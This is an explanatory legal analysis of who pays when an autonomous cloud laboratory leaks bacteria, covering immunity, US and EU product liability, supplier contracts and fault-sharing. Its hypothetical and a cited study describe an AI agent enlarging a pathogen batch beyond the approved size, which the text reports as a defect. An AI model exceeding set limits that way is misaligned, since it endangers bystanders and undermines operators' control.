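American law protects some of the largest research organisations from ordinary claims. Nobody can sue a state for damages in its own courts without its consent, and a public university usually counts as part of the state. Every state has consented to some claims, but often with conditions and a cap on damages.

Texas, for example, caps claims against a state body at $250,000 per injured person and $500,000 per accident. If a public university in Texas had run the invented laboratory, the three patients could have collected at most $500,000 of their $3 million from it, and the customer at most $100,000 for its samples. Hawaii consents to being sued much more broadly, which helps explain how Ekins-Coward could settle with a public university for $6.7 million.

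For damage to property, the Texas rules also require the claimant to show that an employee was careless while using motor-driven equipment and would be personally liable. A robot arm may well be motor-driven equipment, but an AI agent is not an employee, so the claimant would have to find a human mistake behind the agent's command, such as a wrong limit or an ignored warning.

The same problem arises in federal laboratories. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the carelessness of its employees, and the agent is not an employee. The Act also doesn't allow strict liability claims. The Supreme Court decided in 1972 that homeowners couldn't use strict liability to claim for damage from military sonic booms, and the same reasoning would apply to a government laboratory that released a virus.

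The Act also protects decisions that involve policy judgement, such as how much to spend on safety, but it doesn't protect officials who break a specific rule. In 1988, the Supreme Court allowed a family to pursue a claim that regulators had approved a vaccine without the required test data. The family's baby had caught polio from the vaccine. A federal laboratory's decision to use an AI agent might be protected as a policy judgement, but letting the agent exceed a batch size set by the laboratory's own binding rules would be much harder to defend.

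Private contractors run many federal laboratories, including PNNL. The Act generally doesn't cover their carelessness, so a victim would sue the contractor directly. A contractor can sometimes share the government's protection if it did what the government had authorised and directed, but that argument would be weak if its agent had ignored the instructions.

The operator in the invented case is a private company and would have no immunity. The university might have immunity if it is public. Patients who blamed the university's scientist for not passing on the approved batch size could then sue only under the state's conditions, which would not apply if the university were private.

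## Product liability for robots, software and AI models

Product liability depends on the safety of the product sold. If a defective robot, agent or AI model made the three patients at the clinic ill, its maker may have to pay even if the maker took care and so was not negligent. Product liability matters most for the agent developer and the model provider, because most laboratory safety rules don't apply to them.

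### Three kinds of defect

American courts usually recognise three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if every unit shares a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. It has a warning defect if the maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

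| Product | Manufacturing defect | Design defect | Warning defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | One arm leaves the factory with a loose sensor | Every arm keeps moving when its sensor gives no reading | The manual doesn't mention that the sensor misses clear plastic caps |
| Agent | One customer receives a corrupted copy without the volume check | The agent can raise a batch size without asking anyone | The developer doesn't tell customers to enter their own limits |
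| AI model | The provider runs an unfinished version by mistake | Training leaves the model prone to forgetting limits during long tasks | The provider doesn't disclose that its tests found this tendency |

Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, so careful inspection is not a defense. Design and warning claims depend on what was reasonable, and claimants often have to prove much the same things as in negligence.

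Ordinary software rarely has manufacturing defects because every copy is the same. Defects in AI models are harder to classify because identical copies can behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose a model obeys a volume limit in 999 runs out of 1,000. A patient harmed by the other run could argue that the model had departed from its intended design. The provider would answer that it supplied the model it had trained, and that every copy has the same failure rate. The provider probably has the better argument. The patient would then have to prove a design defect, which would probably require expert evidence that a safer model was possible.

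### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) uses a single test for every kind of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect, taking account of the product's foreseeable use, its instructions and the other products likely to be connected to it. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

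The directive covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A laboratory that adds a new agent to a robot arm it bought in 2024 will have equipment under both directives.

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product. The new directive classifies it as one, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a firm that sells another company's agent under its own brand.

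Under the directive, information is not a product, but a file that enables machines to make a physical object is. A published recipe for growing bacteria is information, so it is not a product. The code that tells a robot to follow the recipe looks more like one. However, the directive's examples are files for drills, lathes, mills and 3D printers, and a court would have to decide whether a flask of bacteria is similar enough to the objects those machines make.

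An AI model built into an agent counts as a component. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, an injured person can claim the whole loss from either the agent developer or the model provider. The provider has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the developer's instructions. It could rely on this defence if the developer had designed the agent so that the model never received the maximum batch size.

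Neither firm can use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and another party's mistake, such as the operator's, doesn't reduce the award. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. It isn't obvious who the importer would be when a laboratory in Munich logs in to an agent in California.

The directive doesn't apply to services as such. A cloud laboratory mainly sells a service, so if it enters the wrong batch limit or leaves nobody on call, anyone harmed will usually have to sue for negligence.

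### Updates and learning after sale

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The directive removes this defence for defects in software, updates and connected digital services that are still under the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to send updates. If an agent developer switches to a new AI model and the new model causes a leak, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the version it originally sold was safe.

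The same applies if the product becomes unsafe because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary safety update. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but it makes a developer liable for harm if a missing update makes its agent defective.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. The directive's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The argument that nobody could have foreseen an agent's choice is therefore much weaker under the directive than in a negligence claim.

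An update, or the agent's own learning, may change the agent so much that the law treats it as a new product. The new rules could then probably cover an agent from before December 2026.

### Help with evidence

Injured people must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. The defendant may have to present its records in a form the claimant can understand, rather than just hand over raw logs.

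The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

Another presumption is aimed at complex technology. If a claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, but would still face excessive difficulty proving them after disclosure, the court must presume them. The notes give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that their difficulty is excessive. The presumption should help claimants most in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability.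 The defendant can rebut every presumption.

The disclosure rule applies only to the parties in the lawsuit. Patients who sued only the robot maker couldn't use the rule to get the agent's logs from the model provider, although national law might offer another way to obtain them. Patients therefore have a reason to sue every company that might hold a useful record.

### Why an infected technician can claim and a customer cannot

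Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes. The directive also excludes pure economic loss and damage to data used for professional purposes.

The infected technician and the clinic's patients could therefore claim, because the exclusion for professional use applies only to property. The customer with spoiled samples couldn't, because it is an organisation and the samples were for work. A scientist who personally owned the samples couldn't claim either, because they would still be for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same division, under which businesses that sell AI agents will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

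If the invented accident happened in an EU country, the directive could cover up to $3.6 million of the $4 million in losses. Some of that money might go to insurers, since an insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over the claim.

The directive doesn't cover business losses, which makes some sense because companies can usually insure their property and negotiate over who bears a loss. But a cloud laboratory's customer has had no chance to negotiate with the robot maker or the agent developer, and the directive gives the customer no claim against either.

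An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew. If the product is still under the manufacturer's control, this includes knowledge that appeared after the sale.

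An agent developer might argue that no test could have revealed what its agent would do on a particular night. An English case from 2001, decided under similar rules, suggests that this argument would fail. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions at a time when no test could identify infected bags. The judge rejected the defence because the blood service knew that some bags were infected, even if it couldn't tell which.

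By the same reasoning, an agent developer would need to show that the general problem was undiscoverable. That would be difficult if the agent exceeded a volume limit, because Smith and colleagues had reported GPT-5 doing so by February 2026. The defence would be more plausible if an agent combined two harmless procedures and made a microbe more infectious in a way that no scientist had thought possible.

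The defence also varies between countries. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The German exception might help somebody infected by a modified bacterium that a company had sold, but a bacterium that escaped from a research laboratory may never have been on the market.

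A separate German law is more useful after such an escape because it makes the operator of a genetic engineering laboratory strictly liable for harm caused by a modified organism's engineered properties. The new directive leaves national laws of this kind in place.

### Software that the laboratory wrote or changed

Many laboratories write their own control software, and some build their own AI agents. The European Union treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity.

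Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small businesses, says that firms don't become manufacturers by using software only internally. That is probably right for software they bought. But a cloud laboratory that runs paying customers' experiments with an agent it built has put that agent into service, even if it never sells a copy.

A university group that uses its own agent only for its own research can better argue that its activity isn't commercial. The argument could still fail, because the directive's notes count products made for publicly funded services as commercial. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for any defects in the software.

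A laboratory can also become a manufacturer by modifying a product it bought. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, alter an existing one or increase the risk.

Retraining an agent to handle pathogens would probably meet both conditions if its developer had assessed it only for harmless chemicals, but entering a number in a settings menu wouldn't. Switching off the program that checks volumes is a less clear case, and the answer would depend largely on whether the developer had expected customers to do that. The laboratory would have a defence if the harm came from a part of the product it hadn't changed.

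### How many countries are ready

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and another twelve countries had draft laws. Seven others had taken only initial steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, Januschewsky reports. Austria's public consultation ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

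The delays matter to victims because a directive binds governments, and people generally can't enforce it directly against a company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. A victim who still loses may be able to claim compensation from the state, but that would mean a second lawsuit.

The directive is meant to give the same level of protection everywhere, but the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain there. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

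### Europe's withdrawn AI liability proposal

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims by both companies and individuals. If the customer with spoiled samples had shown that the agent's developer was careless, a court could sometimes have presumed that the carelessness caused the agent's behavior. But the proposal's disclosure rules covered only high-risk AI systems, and most laboratory agents probably wouldn't have been classified as high-risk.

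Some politicians want to revive the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to also cover the testing and development of AI. That could matter for laboratories that try out an agent before its developer puts it on the market. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly provides for regulation and fines, and doesn't create a general right to compensation for people harmed by AI.

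### How American courts judge a design

American product liability is mostly state law, and states use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The test works well for a car that catches fire when parked, but few people know what to expect from a laboratory agent.

Courts are therefore more likely to use the risk-utility test, which applies reasoning like Learned Hand's formula to the design. The test weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. Suppose the robot maker could have added a second camera for $5,000 to check that tubes were capped. If the $4 million leak again has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss over ten years is $40,000. A camera that prevented half of those leaks would reduce that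 loss by $20,000, so leaving it out would look unreasonable.

Claimants in many states must prove that a safer design was feasible. In California, a claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

American law also gives a customer with spoiled samples more protection than the EU directive does. Companies can bring product liability claims, including for damage to business property. The main restriction is the economic loss rule, which generally prevents claims in tort (the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract) when a product damages only itself or causes only financial loss. The Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in 1986, in a case about faulty turbines on several supertankers that had damaged only themselves.

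If a faulty sensor wrecked the robot it came with, the operator would therefore normally have to rely on its contract with the robot maker. The customer could sue the robot maker for damage to its samples, since they are separate property. A café that lost a week's business because officials closed the street still could not sue.

### Expert users and makers of parts

Suppliers of laboratory equipment sell to experts, which gives them a partial defence. In 2008, the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by an air-conditioning technician who said a manufacturer should have warned him about toxic gas from heated refrigerant. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn him because technicians with his training could reasonably be expected to know about the danger.

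A robot maker could similarly argue that it didn't need to warn laboratory staff that an open tube of bacteria is dangerous. An agent developer would find the defence harder to use, because biology training doesn't cover how often a particular agent exceeds its limits. The defence is also mainly about warnings, so it wouldn't excuse a loose sensor.

The clinic's patients were never users and received no warnings. A supplier can sometimes satisfy its duty by warning the business that buys its product. In California, the supplier must show that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to protect other people.

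Model providers may be able to rely on a rule that protects component makers. The supplier of a sound component generally isn't liable for a dangerous finished product unless it substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration caused the defect. This would give a good defence to a provider that merely sold access to a general-purpose model, but one whose engineers helped connect the model to a laboratory, as OpenAI's did in the Boston protein project, could be more exposed to liability.

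### *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and later cases

The best-known American ruling on whether an AI system is a product came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became deeply involved with its chatbots and took his own life. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not ideas or expressions within it.

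Garcia had also sued Google, and the judge let her argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had made the language model and helped to integrate it into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The distinction between an app and its ideas should help people injured by a laboratory robot. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms they had picked using a reference book. The judges would not treat the book's ideas as a product, but they distinguished the book from navigation charts, which courts had treated as products. An agent that suggests a recipe to a scientist resembles the book, but one that sends commands straight to a robot is part of how a machine works, and its developer would have more trouble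 describing those commands as ideas.

In a later case about driving software, a federal jury in Florida divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the manufacturer and the driver. The crash happened while Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system was on and the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible. It accepted that Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings, and Tesla's share of the damages, including punitive damages, was about $243 million. A jury in a laboratory case could similarly divide responsibility between a robot maker and an operator that ignored an alarm.

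More rulings on AI models may follow, as OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths and other harm, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior, another law professor, is more optimistic that they could prove it. She argues, as Casey does, that a court can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself.

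### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI is a product by defining AI systems as products, and it would let injured people sue the systems' developers in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. A business that used an AI system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

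The SAFE AI Act might help the clinic's patients more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The patients were third parties, and nobody intended the larger batch. But the proposal is only a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Whether the Act helped them would also depend largely on whether its final definition of a developer included a small firm that built an agent on somebody else's model.

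### Britain

British product liability law still follows the EU's 1985 directive. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, people injured by a defective product can claim from its maker without proving carelessness. Software inside a robot is part of the robot, so a technician infected because of a software fault could claim from the robot's maker. The Act defines products as goods or electricity, so an AI agent that a laboratory uses over the internet may not count as a product. A laboratory also can't claim for spoiled research samples, because the Act covers property damage only when the property is for private use.

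The Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing the Act in 2025, partly because it predates modern software and AI. For now, someone injured by a cloud-based agent in London would do better to sue for negligence than under the Act.

Northern Ireland must put the new EU directive into law by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so product liability may soon be stricter there than in the rest of the UK.

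### The missed cap

The claim against the robot maker depends on why the sensor missed the open tube. If that particular sensor was faulty, American law would probably treat it as a manufacturing defect and impose strict liability. If every sensor of that type misses clear plastic caps, the claim would be about design or warnings.

A European court would not have to choose between these explanations, because it must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. That test fits a sensor sold to detect open tubes. If one sensor of that type has already proved defective, the court may treat the others as defective too. But if the maker sold the sensor only for finding tubes, and the operator relied on it to check that the tubes were capped, the sensor may have worked as intended. The patients would do better to argue that a robot handling bacteria should stop unless something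 confirms that the cap is on.

The robot maker could also blame the operator for not cleaning the sensor. If dirt was the only problem, the product may not have been defective. If the sensor was also defective, European law would still let the patients claim full damages from the robot maker. Many American states would divide the damages between the two companies.

### The agent's larger batch

It is harder to show that the agent was defective, because the larger batch was within the software's limits. If the developer had supplied a limit far too high for bacteria, the design claim would be fairly simple. If the operator had typed in the wrong number, the developer could say that the agent did what its customer allowed.

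The patients could reply that customers often make typing errors and that a safe agent would ask for confirmation before enlarging a batch of pathogens. European courts must consider foreseeable mistakes by users. In the United States, the patients could argue that the confirmation step was a cheap alternative design.

The model provider would probably be liable only if the model contributed to the mistake. If the agent developer's instructions included the approved size and the model did not follow them, the patients could argue that the model was defective. If the instructions omitted the size, the provider could blame the agent's design.

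All these claims about the batch are open to the objection that a batch of the approved size might have done the same harm. The European presumptions would help the patients at first, since they might only have to show that the larger batch was a likely cause. But the agent developer could rebut the presumptions if tests with a harmless bacterium showed that both batch sizes spilled in the same way. The patients would then need to focus on the sensor.

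## Contracts and the division of losses among several parties

Before the first experiment starts, the companies behind an autonomous laboratory have usually agreed who will bear certain losses. Their contracts can settle most of a dispute between the operator and a customer, such as the one who lost $0.4 million of samples in the hypothetical leak. The contracts can't take away the rights of the three patients at the clinic, who signed no contract, but they affect which company finally pays for the patients' injuries.

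### How a contract moves a loss

Suppose a customer pays $5,000 for an experiment and the operator carelessly ruins $400,000 worth of samples. The customer could claim the full $400,000 if the contract didn't deal with such losses, but most suppliers' contracts do, in several ways.

A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product or service. A supplier that sells its service "as is" promises very little, so the customer has less to sue over. A liability cap sets the most the supplier will pay. A cap at the price of the experiment would cut this claim to $5,000. An exclusion removes liability for a whole type of loss, most often lost profits or lost data, although data may be the only thing a laboratory's customer is buying.

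An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses or liabilities, usually those arising from claims by outsiders. If the university has indemnified the operator and a patient sues the operator, the university has to pay the damages and usually the operator's legal fees.

Contracts also require customers to disclose hazards. This protects staff, because an operator can't take the right precautions against a microbe it doesn't know about. It also shifts liability to the customer, since a customer that misdescribes a sample has broken the contract and may have to pay for the consequences.

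The terms described below are the suppliers' published ones, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better.

### Cloud laboratories

Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) puts nearly all the risk on the customer. Customers may send or create only materials suitable for biosafety level 2 or lower, and must disclose what their samples are. The samples must not be "radioactive, highly volatile, or otherwise dangerous", which fits poorly with the level 2 limit because level 2 laboratories routinely handle microbes that make people ill. Customers also promise that their experiments are not "objectively dangerous to one skilled in the art", and Emerald can seek compensation if that is false.

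Emerald doesn't promise that samples will be safe from loss or damage, and it accepts no responsibility for what other users do. It caps its liability at what the customer paid for the specific experiment that led to the claim. If a customer's samples were in a freezer when somebody else's bacterium contaminated them, there may be no such experiment. Emerald could then argue that the cap is zero, and the customer could argue that it doesn't apply.

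The agreement also allows use of the laboratory "only by a human being", through Emerald's own interfaces, and restricts automated access without written permission. A customer that let its own AI agent send commands to the laboratory might therefore break the contract. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their account, with or without their knowledge, which would include an agent's actions.

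BIOFAB (2017), a laboratory at the University of Washington, was more cautious about materials in its user agreement, accepting only non-pathogenic DNA and standard laboratory strains of *E. coli* and yeast. But it still refused responsibility for samples lost or contaminated through "BIOFAB employee errors, and/or software errors or bugs".

Ginkgo's *General Terms & Conditions* (2025), which cover the automation it supplies to other laboratories, are less one-sided. Ginkgo's liability cap doesn't apply to damages for negligence, so a customer that proved negligence could recover much more than its fees. When outsiders bring claims, the customer must cover "personal injury, property damage or death caused by any Customer Materials", which include its protocols. Ginkgo covers claims that result from its own gross negligence, deliberate misconduct, fraud or serious breach of contract, except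 to the extent that they arise from a protocol the customer wrote.

This arrangement works only if people can tell whose protocol it was. Ginkgo's definition of a protocol includes its parameters, and a batch size would probably be one. If a university wrote a protocol and the operator's agent changed the batch size overnight, each side could blame the other's part of the protocol.

A customer should also be careful when accepting equipment. Under Ginkgo's *Equipment Terms* (2025), the acceptance tests use harmless materials such as water or dye, never anything biological. The tests can show that the robots move liquid correctly, but not that they would contain a pathogen.

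### Robot makers

Hamilton's *General Terms and Conditions of Sale for Service* (2025) exclude repairs after damage caused by "unauthorized software". An agent that writes its own robot code might count as unauthorized, so an operator would be wise to get Hamilton's written approval before connecting one. Hamilton's engineers work from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, so if a robot breaks down on a Friday night, the operator may have to wait until Monday for a repair.

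Opentrons' *General Terms and Conditions of Sale* limit the one-year warranty to faults due solely to the product, "as opposed to the integration into a Buyer system". In an autonomous laboratory, many faults involve the robot, the agent and other machines together, so a maker could often dispute a warranty claim. In another version of its terms, Opentrons refuses to take back contaminated products, so after a leak of bacteria, an operator with a valid warranty claim might be unable to return the faulty robot.

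Opentrons' terms on injuries are more balanced. The buyer and the seller each promise to cover outsiders' claims for injury or property damage caused by their own negligence. Of the arrangements described here, this one comes closest to making the careless party pay, though the two could still disagree when both were careless.

### AI model providers

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes business customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether the outputs suit their purpose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make people who use its agentic features responsible for the agents' actions and require them to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. These terms would presumably require much more oversight for growing a pathogen than for booking a restaurant.

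Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly leave the customer to decide where a person should review the model's outputs.

Both companies promise to cover third-party claims only when they concern intellectual property. They might help an agent developer sued for copying a protocol, but not one sued by an infected patient.

Suppose the agent developer in the invented case had paid its model provider $60,000 over the previous year, and a court ordered the developer to pay the patients $750,000. Even if the model had caused the whole problem, a cap at 12 months' fees would normally limit the developer's claim against the provider to $60,000. OpenAI's customers, in turn, must cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI related to the applications they build, and the cap doesn't apply to that promise. A small developer could therefore owe a large provider far more than the provider could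 owe it. Anthropic asks for a narrower promise, which covers claims about the data customers supply and about prohibited uses.

| Supplier | Usual cap on what it owes a customer | Main exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Emerald Cloud Lab | Price of the experiment | None listed |
| Ginkgo | 12 months' fees | Negligence, fraud, deliberate misconduct, indemnities |
| Hamilton | Amount the customer paid | Gross negligence, deliberate misconduct |
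| Opentrons | Amount the customer paid | None listed |
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, deliberate misconduct, indemnities |
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | Indemnities |

### Limits that courts may not enforce

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. BD Biosciences' *Terms of Use* disclaim liability for "property damage, personal injury or economic loss" caused by certain products. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, applies the liability cap in one version of its American sales terms to claims by the purchaser "or any third party". Neither clause should prevent a claim by an injured neighbour who never accepted it.

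But outsiders can't enforce the contract's promises either. Emerald, Ginkgo and Hamilton all state that their agreements give no rights to anyone else. If the operator had promised the university to keep somebody on call at night, the patients couldn't sue for breach of that promise, but they could still use it as evidence that the operator knew the precaution was sensible.

The law varies on how far companies can limit their liability to each other by contract. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude or limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It can limit its liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the limit is reasonable, and judges consider who had the stronger bargaining position and who could more easily have insured.

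A 1983 House of Lords case shows how a court might treat a cap at the price of an experiment. Farmers paid about £200 for cabbage seed that turned out to be the wrong variety. The crop was worthless, and they lost more than £60,000. The seed merchant's terms limited its liability to a refund or replacement seed. The judges refused to enforce the limit, partly because the merchant could have insured against such claims without raising its prices much. The customer with spoiled samples could make the same argument in England. But an English university that had accepted Emerald's terms, which specify Delaware law and arbitration in California, might not be able to rely on the Act.

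American courts are more willing to enforce limits on damages between businesses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a limit on damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unfair, but a limit on damages for commercial losses is not. Many states refuse to enforce terms that excuse gross negligence or deliberate harm. In 2025, the California Supreme Court ruled that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. A limit would usually still apply to an ordinary mistake, such as typing in the wrong batch size.

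The EU's directive on unfair contract terms protects only consumers, so a university or a biotech company would have to rely on national law. German courts review standard terms between businesses and generally reject any that limit liability for negligent injury.

### How courts divide a loss

When several parties have caused the same harm, an American jury usually gives each a percentage of the fault, as the jury did in the Tesla case. English judges consider how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm. An AI agent can't receive a share, so its choice matters only as evidence against the people and companies that built, configured or supervised it.

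Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and the victims lose whatever they can't collect. Under joint and several liability, as at Pirbright, the victims can collect the whole amount from any one defendant. A defendant that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a contribution claim.

English law makes parties jointly and severally liable when they cause the same damage. American states have many different rules:

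- In California, defendants are jointly liable for medical bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and distress.
- In Texas, a defendant usually has to pay the whole amount only if it was more than 50% responsible. An operator with exactly half the fault would owe only its half.
- Massachusetts, where Ginkgo runs its cloud laboratory, has joint and several liability but generally divides contribution equally among the defendants, regardless of how much each was at fault.

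### The patients' $3 million

Suppose a court finds that four parties helped cause the patients' losses. The operator has 50% of the fault, the agent developer 25%, the robot maker 15% and the university 10%. These shares are illustrative and assume that the larger batch made a difference. The developer should pay $0.75 million but has only $0.2 million and no insurance covering the claim. That leaves $0.55 million unpaid.

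| | Share of fault | Several liability | Joint and several liability | Joint and several, with a full indemnity from the university to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 50% | $1.5 million | $1.87 million | $0 |
| Agent developer | 25% | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Robot maker | 15% | $0.45 million | $0.56 million | $0.56 million |
| University | 10% | $0.3 million | $0.37 million | $2.24 million |
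| Patients' unpaid loss | – | $0.55 million | $0 | $0 |

Under several liability, the patients collect $2.45 million and lose the other $0.55 million, although none of them did anything wrong.

Under joint and several liability, the three parties with money cover the missing amount in proportion to their fault. Their shares of the fault total 75%, so the operator pays 50/75 of the $0.55 million, or about $0.37 million, on top of its own $1.5 million. The robot maker pays another $0.11 million and the university about $0.07 million.

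The patients could collect the full $3 million from the operator instead of pursuing each party separately. The operator would then claim $0.56 million from the robot maker, $0.37 million from the university and whatever the developer had. Its final share would be $1.87 million, but it might have to pay the other $1.13 million up front and wait years to get it back.

The robot maker can reasonably complain that it was responsible for 15% of the harm and pays almost 19% of the damages because another company, which it may never have dealt with, is short of money. But somebody has to bear the missing $0.55 million, and the patients have the weakest connection to the accident. The operator, at least, could have checked the developer's finances before using its agent.

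In many states that use several liability, defendants can also ask the jury to blame someone the patients didn't sue. If the jury assigned 10% of the fault to an absent model provider, the patients would lose another $0.3 million unless they could still sue the provider. This gives them another reason to sue every company that might be at fault, even if the evidence against some of them is weak.

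### How an indemnity changes who finally pays

Suppose the university had promised to cover all outsiders' claims against the operator. The patients would still receive $3 million, but the university would have to reimburse the operator's $1.87 million and pay its own $0.37 million. Its total of $2.24 million would be about three-quarters of the damages, although it bore only a tenth of the fault. Under several liability, its total would be $1.8 million.

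The operator might not be able to enforce such a promise in full. Courts in many states won't make one party pay for another's carelessness unless the contract is very clear about it. Emerald's indemnity covers claims about the customer's samples and its use of the laboratory, but doesn't mention Emerald's own negligence. Delaware law governs the agreement, and Delaware courts are strict on this point, so a customer in the university's position would have a good argument against paying for the operator's half of the fault. Some states also restrict public universities from giving open-ended indemnities.

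An indemnity from the university doesn't stop the patients from suing the operator. If the university refused to pay or ran out of money, the operator would still owe the patients its share of the damages.

A contractual cap on liability can have nearly the same effect as an indemnity. If the patients collected all $3 million from the university, the university would normally claim $1.87 million back from the operator. The operator could reply that its contract with the university limits its liability to the price of one experiment. A court would have to decide whether the cap covered contribution claims as well as claims for breach of contract. The robot maker couldn't use that defence because it has no contract with the university.

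### Clauses that would prevent the worst disputes

The contract should specify who may change the organism, the batch size, the vessel and the machines, and the software should reject changes from anyone else, including the agent. Under such a contract, only the principal investigator in the hypothetical case could have raised the batch size, and only up to the committee's limit. The operator would have entered that limit, and the investigator would have confirmed it before the first run.

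The parties should also agree in advance who is responsible for the agent's choices. One workable rule is to hold whoever set the software's limits responsible for changes within them, and the agent developer responsible for changes that get past them. The invented batch was within the limits, so under this rule the party that set them too high would be responsible.

Another clause should require each company to keep its logs for at least as long as an injured person has to sue, often two or three years, and preferably longer to allow for contribution claims. The agent developer needs its own copy of the logs. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, so a developer that changed providers soon after an accident could lose evidence.

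Suppliers often reserve the right to stop work. Emerald Cloud Lab can cancel or refuse any experiment, and Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, can cancel an order for biosafety or biosecurity reasons under its *Supply Terms and Conditions*. The customer needs a similar right, and a phone line that is staffed at night. The contract should describe how to stop safely, since a robot could halt with an open tube in its gripper. It should also settle who pays for the wasted experiment, because a scientist who expects a $20,000 bill for a false alarm may wait too long to call.

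Finally, the operator and the university should ask for proof of insurance before anyone connects the agent. They should read the policy as well as the certificate, because the policy may exclude harm involving AI or microbes. If the developer had held $0.75 million of insurance that covered this leak, it could have paid its whole share, and the patients would have recovered the full $3 million even under several liability.

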